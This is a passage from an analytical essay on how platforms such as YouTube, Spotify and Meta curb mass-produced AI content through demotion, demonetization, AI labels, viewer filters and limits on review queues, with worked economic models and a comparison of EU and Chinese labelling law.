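Companies have reasons to prefer reduction that have little to do with fairness. People at several platforms told Gillespie some of them in private. Demoting a post is less likely to bring accusations of censorship than deleting it. It also lets a company act against content that it considers bad but has trouble defining, such as slop. Gillespie adds that a platform can still earn advertising revenue from people who seek the content out.

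Since September 2021, Facebook has published a list of the kinds of content it demotes, but The Verge found that it had not explained how much distribution a demoted post loses. Officials said they feared that more detail would help people game the system. That seems a reasonable concern about disclosing exact thresholds, but it is a poor reason for refusing to tell an author that their post has been demoted.

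### The defense of demotion

Howard and Beatriz Kira developed the moral case for demotion in a paper, and Howard explains the argument in the podcast. They borrow five tests from international human rights law. A restriction on speech must have a legitimate aim, follow clear rules announced in advance, be capable of achieving its aim, be no harsher than necessary, and do more good than harm.

Howard thinks demotion can often pass these tests where removal fails. His example is a video promoting an aggressive form of intermittent fasting. Seeing such a video occasionally probably does little harm, but a feed full of them could endanger a vulnerable person. Removing every such video would therefore restrict more speech than necessary, while demotion can keep them from filling a feed. He acknowledges that the argument depends on guesses about the effects of speech, which social scientists would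 need to check.

Howard (2024) argues in *The Ethics of Social Media* that platforms have a duty not to amplify otherwise innocent speech that becomes wrongfully harmful only through amplification. This reasoning suits cumulative harm because it doesn't require the person who posts to have done anything wrong. For example, a platform that recommends thousands of dull AI history videos could be at fault even though someone who uploads one is not.

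Emily McTernan, the podcast's host, objected that demotion may not prevent the harm if people can still find the content, but if almost nobody can find it, the platform has in effect removed it. She compared strong demotion to a state that allows a book's publication but keeps the few copies in a bunker. Howard accepted that severe demotion approaches removal, and said that the right degree depends on the aim. This is a fair answer, but it means that a platform can't defend its decision by saying it only demoted the content unless it also says by how much.

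A platform needs evidence about total exposure before it can claim that demotion achieves its aim. Howard also says that demotion does so almost by definition, because it reduces visibility. That is true of a single post, but the harm he describes comes from the whole stream, and Vincent and colleagues found no lasting fall in total engagement. If producers respond to a penalty by posting more, each post can lose half its audience while viewers see as many posts as before.

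Howard distinguishes demotion from the ordinary sorting of a feed. If Netflix stops suggesting horror films to someone who never watches them, it has made no judgment about horror. When a platform demotes a post for everyone because it considers the post harmful or wrong, he thinks the author should at least be able to look up the decision in their settings. Some companies have told him that publishing the general policy is enough.

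Slop is an awkward case because a platform can describe reducing its reach as either ordinary sorting or a judgment about what people should see. Showing fewer AI-generated cat videos to people who skip them is ordinary sorting. But if the platform also withholds them from people who watch them to the end, it has judged that those people should see something else, and the creator has the same claim to an explanation as the author of a demoted political post, even if the company calls it a matter of quality.

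### From misinformation to slop

The strike system that Vincent and colleagues studied depended on fact-checkers, who could point to a false statement and explain what was wrong with it. Owners could then dispute the verdict with evidence or accept it and publish a correction. A video of a cat in a raincoat has no statement to check, so a platform has to rely on a classifier's estimate of how it was made or a judgment of its quality, and both are harder to contest.

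Penalties on particular sources are also less useful when there are so many sources. A misinformation website would lose its name and regular readers by starting again elsewhere, but a slop channel may have neither, and its owner can open another in minutes. Thousands of people who each post one video a week might never collect two strikes.

AI slop may be easier to reduce because it depends on recommendations. Facebook groups have members and websites can have loyal readers, so both can keep an audience after a demotion. A new AI channel with no followers gets most of its views from strangers' feeds. If recommendations account for 90% of its watch time, a 70% cut in recommended viewing would lower its total watch time by 63%, and few viewers are likely to search for the channel by name. The same cut would have much less effect on a conspiracy theorist with a million subscribers.

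The amounts also differ. Borderline content was under 1% of US viewing on YouTube, whereas 104 of the 500 Shorts in Kapwing's test were AI-generated. A 70% cut would leave about 31 of these and free 73 places. If other AI videos that the classifier missed fill those places, the feed will hardly improve. Mistakes would also cause many more people to lose income than in a campaign against flat-earth videos.

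Demotion and complete exclusion may differ most in how easily an operator can replace lost views. A channel that posts 50 videos a day, each with 1,000 views, gets 50,000 views from a day's videos. If demotion halves the views per video, the operator can make up the loss by posting 100 a day, which costs little when AI makes the videos. Complete exclusion is harder to overcome, but it works only on the videos that the classifier catches. If the classifier misses 30% of them, the operator can restore the original total by posting a little more than three times as many, provided that the extra videos do equally well.

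A platform could avoid this by limiting the recommended views each operator gets per day across all their videos and channels, instead of limiting the views per video. The 50-video channel would then gain nothing by posting 500. The platform would still have to identify which channels belong to the same operator, and the limit would not affect many separate people who each stay well below it.

When AI-generated videos come from many separate uploaders, a limit would have to apply to each viewer's feed. For example, a platform could decide that these videos will make up no more than one in 20 in the feed of anyone who hasn't asked for more. Uploads could then double without people seeing more of them, as long as the platform can recognize the videos. But AI videos would have to compete with one another for those places, and an animator who spent a month on a film with AI tools could lose out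 to a channel that made 50 videos that morning. The platform would therefore still need some way to judge quality, at least among AI videos.

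## Withdrawing payment

Anyone who makes 50 videos in a morning is probably doing it for money, so a platform can respond by leaving the videos online but no longer paying for them. This is called demonetization. It suits harmful uses that fall within usage policies because a company can refuse to pay for something without having to argue that nobody should see it.

### How bulk producers earn

YouTube shares advertising revenue with channel owners according to how many people watch their videos and see the ads. MPR News (2025) reported on one maker of AI videos who spent an hour or two on each and earned $9,000 in his best month, more than he expected to make in a year at his first job after graduating. Bloomberg's *YouTube Creators Find a New Consumer for AI Slop* (2025) describes a YouTuber showing her million-plus followers how to turn nonsense lyrics from ChatGPT into an animated children's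 video within minutes.

Kapwing estimated that 278 YouTube channels that post only slop earned about $117 million a year as of October 2025, according to Search Engine Journal. That averages about $420,000 per channel. Kapwing can't see YouTube's payments, and the real total would be lower if YouTube had already stopped paying some of the channels.

Social networks also run bonus programs that pay more for posts that get more views and engagement. Tech Policy Press put the number of Facebook's publishing partners at close to 3.8 million. Spotify instead divides a monthly pool of royalties. Label Worx's *How Spotify Royalty Calculations Work Regarding Minimum Stream Eligibility* explains that a track with 1% of the streams gets 1% of the pool. Each play of a mass-produced song therefore takes a little money from every other artist, even if the listener enjoyed it.

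These systems all pay according to audience size, regardless of how much work went into the content. A thousand videos with 100 views each can earn about as much as one video with 100,000 views, and AI has made the thousand videos much cheaper to make.

### The break-even point

Suppose a video costs $0.50 to make and earns $0.80 from advertising. If the platform halves its views, the video earns $0.40 and loses $0.10, so the operator has no reason to make another. Now suppose better AI tools cut the cost to $0.10. With half the views, the video still makes a profit of $0.30, the same as the more expensive video made with full views. The platform would have to cut its views by 87.5% to eliminate the profit.

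If a video costs *c* to make and would earn *R* without any cut in views, the platform can eliminate the profit by cutting views by the fraction 1 − *c*/*R*. As *c* approaches zero, the necessary cut approaches 100%.

| Cost per video | Cut in views that wipes out the profit | Operator's result per video if payment ends |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 37.5% | −$0.50 |
| $0.10 | 87.5% | −$0.10 |
| $0.01 | 98.75% | −$0.01 |

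Without payment, a video loses money if it cost anything to make. An operator can respond to demotion by posting more videos, but posting more unpaid videos only adds to the loss.

This holds only if the platform ends payment completely. If it catches some of an operator's channels and keeps paying the others, the same formula applies to the share of income it cuts off. If each video costs ten cents to make, the platform would have to stop 87.5% of the operator's income. Partial demonetization, like demotion, therefore becomes less effective as production gets cheaper.

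Creators respond to lost income, including some whom a platform would want to keep. In *YouTube Advertising Crackdown Puts Some Creators Out of Work*, Davies (2017) reported that an effort to remove ads from offensive videos had accidentally cost some creators as much as 80% of their monthly sales. Some stopped posting, and others moved to rival sites such as Twitch.

### YouTube's rule on inauthentic content

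Channels that want a share of YouTube's revenue have to join its Partner Program, which has stricter rules than the site as a whole. One rule denied payment for "repetitious content". On July 15, 2025, YouTube renamed this category "inauthentic content" and specified that it included mass-produced videos. The company called the change a minor update and said such content had never been eligible.

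The new definition covered videos that seemed to be made from a template with little variation, or that were easy to replicate at scale. Examples included slideshows with little or no narration, and AI content made from generic templates without the creator's own insight. YouTube applied the rule to whole channels, so some violating videos could end payment for all of a channel's videos. Its reviewers can't watch everything, so they may look at a channel's main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, and the videos that account for most of its watch time. Looking across a channel is sensible because repetition can't be judged from a single video.

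In July 2026, YouTube replaced the term again, with three categories. "Generic or repetitive content" keeps most of the old rule. "Unsatisfying or off-putting content" includes emotionally manipulative formulas, such as a series about animals in exaggerated peril. The third category covers AI personas that pose as human experts on sensitive topics, such as an AI "doctor" recommending remedies. According to Net Influencer's *YouTube's Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*, Matt Halprin, YouTube's head of trust and safety, said that creators had not found the word "inauthentic" very useful and that the underlying policy was the same.

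TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026) described the same update as a tightening, and the change in wording gives that description some support. In June, YouTube still told creators on its page that they could earn money if "the average viewer can clearly tell" one video from another. By August, that assurance was gone. A channel that gave every endangered animal a different story could pass the June test but still lose its income under the category of off-putting content. YouTube may already have been refusing to pay such channels, but their owners could hardly have learned that from the June page.

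The update also bases the rule less on conduct and more on quality, so reviewers will disagree more often, for example about whether a video is "unsatisfying". The rule on AI personas is easier to apply, though it seems to deny payment even when the persona's advice is correct.

### The January 2026 removals

In January 2026, Kapwing reported that 16 of the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels had disappeared or lost all their videos. Together, the 16 channels had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, and Kapwing estimated their combined earnings at $9.8 million a year, according to Net Influencer. One of the largest made videos based on the cartoon *Dragon Ball*, and another offered quizzes about Jesus.

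The Next Web's *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* says YouTube terminated all 16 channels under its policy on inauthentic content. YouTube gave The Verge a different account, reported by Roth (2026) in *YouTube's top AI slop channels are disappearing*. Of the channels Kapwing flagged, YouTube had removed 11 for violating its rules against spam, deceptive practices and scams, and had suspended one from the Partner Program. The owners had renamed, hidden or deleted the rest. By that account, only one channel lost its payments and stayed up, so the January action is poor evidence about demonetization.

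The January removals suggest that many prominent slop channels were breaking a rule that YouTube had not enforced against them. Other slop channels were still among the world's 50 most popular afterward, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels*. Kapwing had published its list of channels two months before the removals. In September 2026, YouTube again acted after outsiders supplied the names. Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026) reports that YouTube terminated 20 channels for spam, including all 13 that Semafor had identified as making cheap political videos for advertising money.

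Two channels that made fake movie trailers with AI provide better evidence of how producers respond to losing payment. YouTube suspended Screen Culture and KH Studio from the Partner Program. To regain payment, they made the corrections YouTube required for readmission. Once they were earning again, they went back to breaking the rules on spam and misleading descriptions, a spokesperson said in TheWrap's *YouTube Terminates 2 Channels Over Fake AI Movie Trailers*. YouTube then removed both channels.

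### Creators who never show their faces

Many people made videos without appearing on camera long before AI could generate such videos. In June 2026, The Next Web reported that these "faceless" creators were losing views and income, although some had never used AI. Doctor NOS, a YouTuber who appears in his videos, said of people making similar content without showing their faces that "most of them are getting demonetised". Some creators had begun hiring cheap on-camera hosts through freelancing sites. Digiday quotes another creator, who feared that YouTube would call his channel repetitious although each video told a different animal's story.

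This testimony comes from people with income at stake, and it doesn't show how many channels YouTube misjudged. YouTube says it looks at the substance of a channel. Halprin said the rules apply equally whether a creator used AI, computer graphics or no special tools. The rule on repetitive content doesn't require creators to show their faces. A suspended creator has 21 days to appeal and can reapply after 90 days.

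But a separate rule, on reused content, partly supports the complaint. YouTube can stop paying a whole channel if its reviewers "cannot clearly tell" that the owner made the videos. YouTube's examples of acceptable content include videos that mainly feature the uploader, and borrowed material in which the creator appears or explains what they added. Faceless creators can meet this standard with an explanation, but creators who appear on camera can meet it more easily.

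Showing a face on camera is weak evidence of original work. The "ghost creators" Semafor exposed were human actors who read scripts while posing as independent commentators, so they would have passed any test based on faces. Asking for raw recordings and project files would be fairer to a careful narrator, although AI may soon make those easy to fake too.

### Spotify's minimum

Spotify can apply its main payment rule without anyone judging a song. Since April 2024, a track has earned recording royalties only if it had at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. It also needs a minimum number of different listeners. According to *Track monetization eligibility*, Spotify keeps that number secret so that people can't qualify by replaying their own songs.

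Tracks below the threshold had earned an average of $0.02 a month, according to Spotify's *Why don't songs with fewer than 1,000 annual streams earn recording royalties*. An uploader with 100,000 such tracks would have earned about $2,000 a month and now earns nothing from them. Uploading more tracks wouldn't help, because each one has to reach the threshold separately. Spotify said it wanted to stop uploaders from earning "pennies from an extremely high volume of tracks" (quoted in Hypebeast's *Spotify Has a New System for Paying Streaming Royalties*, 2023).

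The threshold also takes money from beginners, and RouteNote's *Why Spotify says its 1,000-stream rule is fairer than it looks* describes a report that criticized it for this. At the average rate, a beginner loses 24 cents a year per song. Spotify replies that it keeps none of the money. Tracks below the threshold make up about 0.5% of streams, so at 2024 royalty levels more than $50 million a year would go to other artists.

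Spotify had a similar problem with recordings of rain and white noise before AI music became common. Some uploaders cut the noise into 30-second tracks, so an hour of listening counted as 120 streams. Fortune (2023) reported that Spotify decided to pay only for noise tracks of at least two minutes, which reduces the hour to 30 streams. Spotify also planned to pay a fifth of the earlier rate per stream, according to Houghton in *Spotify is now calculating royalties differently*. Together, the two changes would cut the income from an hour of rain by 95% without stopping anyone from listening to it.

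Spotify announced in September 2025 that it had removed 75 million tracks in twelve months, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'*. That is about 205,000 a day. Even a year later, Deezer was receiving fewer than 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, so much of what Spotify removed was probably other spam or a backlog. Spotify removed all of these tracks after the 1,000-stream threshold took effect, which suggests that the threshold had not ended bulk uploading. Uploaders often send the same track to several services, so a track that earns nothing on Spotify may still earn money elsewhere.

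### How well Meta enforces its payment rules

The most detailed outside evidence on enforcement concerns false claims on Facebook. The nonprofit WHAT TO FIX worked with Raskrinkavanje, a Bosnian fact-checking organization that was one of Meta's partners, on *Demonetizing Repeat Disinformers* (2026). The report covers 290 Facebook pages that Raskrinkavanje had fact-checked at least ten times between 2020 and 2025. It compares the dates of Raskrinkavanje's "false" ratings with archived records of which pages Meta was paying.

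Only 51 of the 290 pages (18%) had ever joined a payment program. Meta may have turned the others away, or they may never have applied. But Meta invited nine of the repeat offenders to its new invitation-only program, including the page with the most fact-checks, 464. The number of false ratings did not consistently predict whether Meta would restrict a page, and some pages received up to 30 false ratings during one payment contract. Meta also seems to have cut off some accounts from one program while still letting them earn from another.

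Of the accounts that did lose payment, 84% got it back. More than half of the restrictions ended within a month, and some lasted only two days. The study doesn't report how many accounts the 84% is based on, but there were at most 51. The study also relies on one fact-checker in a small market, and Meta could have cancelled some ratings for reasons the researchers couldn't see. Meta did not respond to their questions before publication.

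Even with those limits, the findings are discouraging for efforts to demonetize slop. Meta's rules already barred payment for content that fact-checkers had rated false, and a partner organization was telling it which posts those were. No one provides similar ratings for content that is merely dull, such as many cat videos. Short suspensions also do little to deter producers. An account that loses one month's payment in a year keeps about 92% of its income, while the producer of ten-cent videos would have to lose 87.5% of its income before giving up.

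A platform can make the penalty harder to absorb by keeping money it has not yet paid out. YouTube can withhold earnings linked to violations and delay payment for up to 90 days while it investigates. WHAT TO FIX also recommends that Meta restrict every payout account the same person manages. Payment records could then help connect an operator's channels even when a system like Google's finds no pattern in their uploads.

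### Producers who don't need the platform's money

Some operators can make money without any payment from the platform by using videos to send viewers to a shop, a paid newsletter or a scam. If a video costs ten cents to make and one viewer in a thousand makes a purchase that earns the operator a $1 commission, 1,000 views bring in ten times the video's cost. As videos get cheaper to make, even a very small outside income is enough to keep such a channel going. YouTube's *Spam Policy* forbids content made solely to drive people to other sites, but it may not cover a video that also tells a story about a cat.

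Other operators want influence. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network that covered the war in Ukraine with synthetic presenters and AI-written scripts. Ending payment should stop its operators if they want advertising revenue, but they may accept the loss as a small expense if they want to change opinions about the war. Platform payments may also help support some influence operations. In July 2026, WHAT TO FIX reported that pro-Russian influence actors under EU sanctions still appeared to have access to Meta's payment tools, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Removing that access would at least stop Meta from helping to fund them.

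Payment rules also do not deter people who post a few AI videos for fun and have never earned money from them. Money was not the only motive for bug reports either, since they kept arriving at several times their 2024 rate after curl ended its bounties.

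## Labels and viewer controls

An AI label is a notice to viewers that AI made or altered a piece of content. Unlike a payment rule, it can apply to someone who posts AI videos for fun, and it doesn't directly reduce anyone's reach or income. These differences may explain why disclosure and labeling were three times as common as limits on payment among the platforms that Gao and colleagues studied.

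### Three sources and two purposes

A label can come from the creator ticking a box when uploading, the platform's detector classifying the content by how it looks or sounds, or a provenance signal in the file. Identical labels can therefore rest on very different evidence. Creators can lie, detectors can be wrong, and files can lose their metadata.

Some platforms show viewers whether the uploader or the platform applied an AI label. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, TikTok uses "Creator labeled as AI-generated" when the uploader declared it and "Contains AI-generated media" when the platform added the label. YouTube's labels don't show this difference. However, creators on YouTube can remove labels added by its internal detector, where mistakes are most likely, but not labels based on more reliable signals.

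Labels also serve two purposes, to tell people how content was made and to warn them that it could mislead. An accurate AI-generated diagram of the heart needs only the first kind of label. Real footage of an old flood, captioned as this week's news, needs only the second, because nobody used AI to make it.

Instagram, TikTok and YouTube try to use one label both to disclose AI use and to warn viewers that content may be deceptive. They require creators to disclose AI use only if the result looks or sounds realistic, which suggests a concern about deception, but the label mentions only AI. Viewers who see Instagram's "AI info" label have to guess whether it is a neutral fact or a warning.

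### What the law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires machine-readable marks on AI content and visible labels on some of it. "Deployers", the people and organizations that use AI professionally, must visibly disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check doesn't count as review, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

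Systems already on the market when Article 50 took effect in August had until December 2, 2026 to comply with the marking duty, as the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. This grace period did not cover visible disclosure.

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The Commission reads "existing" broadly, to include things that could plausibly exist. A photorealistic flood in an invented town could therefore be a deepfake, but a cartoon video of a cat in a raincoat would not. The AI provider must still put a hidden mark in the cat video, but nobody has to show viewers a label.

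The Act also exempts personal use. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the example of someone who posts deepfakes on social media in a personal capacity. That person need not disclose them, but someone who regularly earns money from such posts must. Platforms that only host the content have no duty under Article 50 either. The Commission "strongly" encourages them to preserve marks and labels, and a separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists labels among the measures the largest platforms could take against serious risks.

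China's rules go further. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in force since September 1, 2025, cover AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes, whether or not anyone could mistake them for real. Users who publish such content must declare it. Nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label, or supply tools for doing so. A user can ask an AI provider for output without a visible label, but the user then becomes responsible for labeling it, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

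Chinese platforms must also check uploads and word the notice according to the evidence. They label content as AI-generated if its metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if they only detect traces of AI. An uploader's declaration warrants doubt because, for example, a politician's ally could repost a genuine, embarrassing recording and declare it synthetic.

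| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Required from AI providers | Required from AI providers |
| Content that needs a visible label | Deepfakes, and unreviewed text on public matters | AI content of every type |
| People posting for fun | Exempt | Must declare AI content |
| Platforms that only host content | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must look for marks and add notices |

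By early September 2026, a Chinese campaign against AI misuse had removed 5.61 million items and acted against more than 49,000 accounts, according to *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. The campaign targeted impersonation, violent or vulgar content and harm to minors as well as labeling violations, so the totals don't show how often people break the labeling rules or what share of AI content in China carries a label.

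### How much content gets a label

The best figures for Europe come from the audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues in August and September 2026. Using new accounts, they searched each platform for 15 words related to public risks, such as "war" and "migrants", and five related to AI, such as "deepfake". They collected 10,722 usable posts. Labels appeared on 34% of the Instagram posts, 21% of those from TikTok, 12% from YouTube and 5% from X. These shares don't show how much AI content the platforms missed.

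At least two researchers independently judged each post in a random sample of 500. They applied the Commission's definition of a deepfake from the standpoint of a viewer with little digital experience. Of the 400 posts from the risk searches, 43 were deepfakes, and only 14 of those (33%) had an AI label. Deepfakes in the sample with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

The paper's abstract calls these labels "platform-applied", but on X and YouTube the researchers could not tell them apart from labels that creators added with the platform's tool, so the count seems to include both. The platforms' own detection may therefore have caught less than a third. With only 43 deepfakes, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way. The researchers counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Five posts they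 had judged genuine or unclear carried AI labels.

Labels were more common on posts from the AI searches, perhaps because people who write "madewithai" in a caption aren't trying to hide their use of AI. Visible marks inside the picture did little more to inform viewers. Of 141 posts that were AI-generated or 3D-rendered, 31 had such a mark, but 14 of those had only a small Gemini symbol in the corner, which viewers wouldn't understand unless they knew Google's logo.

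A second test did not require judging what was AI-made. On September 21, the researchers used ten popular tools to generate 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They uploaded all 17 to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube as well. A day later, the platforms had labeled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%). Two of the files, both from the generator Luma, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. Excluding those two files, the platforms had labeled 34 of 52 uploads (65%).

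Instagram labeled 14 of its 17 uploads and X labeled only seven, but the choice of AI tool mattered at least as much. All seven uploads from Google's Gemini received a label, compared with one of seven from Kling AI, a Chinese generator whose files carried metadata but no verifiable C2PA manifest. TikTok and YouTube both say they read C2PA metadata, yet neither labeled any of the OpenAI files, which contained it. X doesn't disclose its methods, but it labeled both OpenAI files.

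The platforms also stripped most of the provenance signals. When the researchers downloaded their own posts, the signals that remained were mainly those that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools can detect. If someone downloads such a video and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has less evidence of its origin. TikTok did consistently write its own AI labels into the files, a practice other platforms could easily copy.

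These results are still better than those of an earlier test by Indicator, in which Instagram labeled only 14% of uploads and TikTok about a third. The two tests used different sets of AI tools, so they give only a rough idea of the improvement.

### What labels do to viewers

Without labels, people are poor at recognizing AI text. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 LinkedIn users four unlabeled posts each. A person had written one before 2020, and AI had altered the other three. Participants' guesses were 49% accurate, about the same as chance, and when unsure they tended to assume that a human had written the post. AI alteration had no detectable effect on how trustworthy a post seemed. Readers gave higher ratings to posts when the prompt had told the model to add an idea that the original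 author had never mentioned.

Experiments that add a label to text have produced conflicting results. Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Hosts seemed less trustworthy when labeled as using an AI writing assistant. In a larger experiment in 2024, Li and Yang put AI labels on both AI-generated misinformation and human-written content, and found no significant effect on how accurate or credible the content seemed. The results may differ because Airbnb guests are judging a host's character, while news readers are judging a claim.

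Research on labeling AI images and video has found both benefits and harms. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite several studies in which labels helped people recognize AI content and resist misinformation. But labels can make people doubt true claims that come with an AI picture. They can also make unlabeled misleading AI content more believable, presumably because people take the missing label as a sign of authenticity. However, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, cite a 2023 study of labels on news in which unlabeled misinformation gained no credibility.

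Viewers can reasonably trust unlabeled content a little more when a platform labels some AI-made videos. Suppose 20 out of 100 realistic videos are AI-made, and the platform labels seven of the 20. Before the labels, a viewer should have been 80% confident that any given video was real. Of the 93 videos without labels, 80 are real, so the viewer's confidence in an unlabeled video should rise to 86%. But a viewer who treats a missing label as proof that a video is real will be wrong about the other 13, which probably include the videos whose makers deliberately removed the signals used for labeling.

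Even when people notice a label and believe it, the content may still influence them. A 2026 paper by Clark and Lewandowsky, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found that deepfake videos continued to influence people despite transparency warnings, though the warnings may still have reduced that influence. Disclosure clearly matters in some settings. In a 2019 experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, people bought significantly less once they knew the sales agent was a chatbot.

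A customer can respond to a disclosure by refusing to buy, but someone who has watched a video has already formed an impression. This matters for synthetic self-promotion, because voters could know that AI drew a candidate as a soldier and still think the candidate is brave.

### When creators will disclose honestly

Two other 2026 papers that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite found that engagement can fall when content carries an AI label, which gives creators a reason to hide their use of AI. In Wu and colleagues' mathematical model, a creator who uses AI can disclose or conceal it at the same production cost, so the choice depends only on income.

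Let *v* be the value of the content to viewers who don't know that AI made it. With a label, viewers value it at only *fv*, where *f* is between 0 and 1 and depends on the type of content. It might be close to 1 for funny cats and much lower for personal essays. The platform catches concealed AI with probability *β*. A creator who is caught gets the label anyway, suffers a further loss of trust that multiplies the value by *k*, and pays a penalty *p*. Disclosure pays at least as well as concealment if

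*fv* ≥ (1 − *β*)*v* + *β*(*fkv* − *p*)

which rearranges to

*f* ≥ [(1 − *β*)*v* − *βp*] ÷ [*v*(1 − *βk*)]

The table shows the lowest *f* at which honesty is advantageous, assuming AI content is as good as human work (*v* = 1) and using the paper's illustrative value of *k* = 0.8.

| Chance of detection (*β*) | Penalty (*p*) | Lowest *f* at which disclosure pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | 0.77 |
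| 60% | 0.3 | 0.42 |
| 90% | None | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0 (disclosure always pays) |

If there is no penalty for hiding AI use and a 60% chance of detection, creators disclose it only when their audience hardly minds. Creators whose audiences care most about AI use either hide it or avoid AI altogether. Voluntary labels will therefore be most common where they are least useful to viewers.

The model assumes that detection is right more than half the time. This is plausible for files with intact provenance signals, but much too optimistic for realistic video without them. In the test by Liang and colleagues, specialized detectors caught only 3% to 8% of the fakes. If *β* is 5%, disclosure is worthwhile only when *f* is at least 0.99. To make everyone disclose, the platform would need a penalty 19 times the value of the item, which in practice might mean closing the account. That penalty would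 be hard to justify when the detector also flags human-made work. The model avoids this problem by assuming that human creators can appeal at no cost and always win.

In Wu and colleagues' model, a platform gains from requiring disclosure only when the quality of AI content and the savings from using it are both moderate. Once AI content is good enough, the platform earns more by relying on its detector alone. If it has to require disclosure anyway, its most profitable penalty is zero. Mandatory disclosure lowers creators' total profit in every case. If this is right, platforms' commercial interest in honest labels may fade as AI improves, which is an argument for making disclosure a legal requirement.

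### Letting viewers choose

Pinterest and TikTok both have settings for seeing less AI content, and in October 2026 Deezer announced a toggle for filtering AI music. Gao and colleagues counted such controls together with educational pages, so their figures don't show how many platforms had a working control. Little public evidence exists on how many people use these settings or how much the settings change their feeds.

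The main attraction of a filter is that people don't have to agree on what slop is. Those who enjoy AI cat videos can keep watching them, and others can opt out. This partly answers the objection that critics are bad at predicting which popular art will last. But filtering out AI content is a crude way to avoid low quality, because it would hide careful work made with AI tools and keep worthless videos made without them.

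A filter also misses AI videos that the platform fails to recognize. In the earlier example, it would remove the seven labeled videos. If similar unlabeled videos took their places, about 14 of every 100 would still be AI-made. If one viewer in ten turned on the filter, and everyone watched the same amount, views of AI videos across the platform would fall by only 3%.

A platform could increase the effect by turning the filter on by default for everyone, or for all children, and letting people turn it off. But most people probably never change their settings, so for creators this would be close to being excluded from recommendations.

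Filters also weaken the incentive to disclose AI use. Suppose a creator's videos keep 90% of their value when labeled. That is above the 0.77 in the first row of the table, so the creator does better to disclose. If a fifth of the audience then filters out labeled videos, the creator keeps only 72% (0.9 × 0.8) and does better to hide the AI use. A popular filter could therefore reduce the number of labels it needs to work.

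### Labels and volume

The history channel that posts 50 videos a day could satisfy a labeling rule by having software tick a box for each upload. Inception Point AI mass-produced its podcasts even though the hosts introduced themselves as AI. The model of disclosure is of limited use for understanding such producers because each creator in it makes only one item, but it suggests that those with indifferent audiences will label everything and keep publishing.

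Labels make it quicker to sort through a feed. If a label lets someone skip a video after one second instead of ten, seven labeled videos in every hundred save that person about a minute. This helps people who dislike AI content, but the seven videos still take up places in the feed that other videos could have had. The benefit may also shrink as AI tools spread. If a label covers any use of AI and most creators use some, viewers will see it so often that they stop noticing it.

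Platforms can do more about the volume of AI content by using labels in their own systems, either to estimate how common it is or to limit its share of each feed. But a limit that applies only to labeled videos gives creators another reason to hide their use of AI. A cap on each operator's recommended views avoids this problem because it applies whether or not videos are labeled.

Labels help least when someone has to examine every submission. A maintainer who knows that AI wrote a 300-line bug report still has to find out whether the flaw exists.

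## Limiting submissions where people must review them

Where people must review every submission, the number of submissions that reach them matters most. A software maintainer has to read even the bug report at the bottom of the list, since it could describe the worst flaw in the program, whereas viewers of a video feed stop scrolling before they reach a dull video at the bottom. Ranking can put promising reports first, but it doesn't shorten the list unless the maintainer rejects the rest unread. Journals, preprint servers and fiction magazines have the same problem.

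### A queue that grows by six a day

Suppose a project's reviewers can clear 10 items a day and receive 8 that people wrote. If AI adds another 8, 16 arrive each day and the backlog grows by 6 a day. After 30 days, 180 items are waiting, and a new one at the back of the line will wait 18 days. Curl's security team was close to this position in May 2026. Stenberg, the project's founder, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), that the backlog "just grows" unless the team handles reports about as fast as they arrive.

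If a screen then rejects 70% of the AI items and 5% of the human ones, the reviewers receive 2.4 AI items and 7.6 human ones a day, exactly the 10 they can handle. The screen also rejects 0.4 human items a day, or 146 a year, so about one in 15 rejected items is a person's own work.

More generally, let *C* be the number of items reviewers can clear in a day, *H* and *A* the numbers of human and AI items that arrive, and *f* the share of human items that the screen wrongly rejects. The backlog stops growing if the screen rejects at least this share of AI items:

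*r* = 1 − [*C* − *H*(1 − *f*)] ÷ *A*

*r* is 70% with 8 AI items a day, 85% with 16, and 97% with 80. As AI items become easier to produce, the screen therefore has to become nearly perfect, which is hard when many submissions mix human and AI writing.

Matching intake to capacity isn't quite enough either, because the backlog of 180 items would remain. Arrivals also vary from day to day, and reviewers can't use spare hours on a quiet Monday to read what arrives on Tuesday. In the simplest textbook model, where arrivals and review times are random, the average number of items waiting is *ρ*² ÷ (1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is intake divided by capacity. With a capacity of 10 items a day, about three items are waiting on average if 8 arrive each day, and about 18 if 9.5 arrive. With 10 arrivals a day, the line has no stable length. The project in the example should therefore aim for an intake clearly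 below 10 a day.

### What open-source projects have written down

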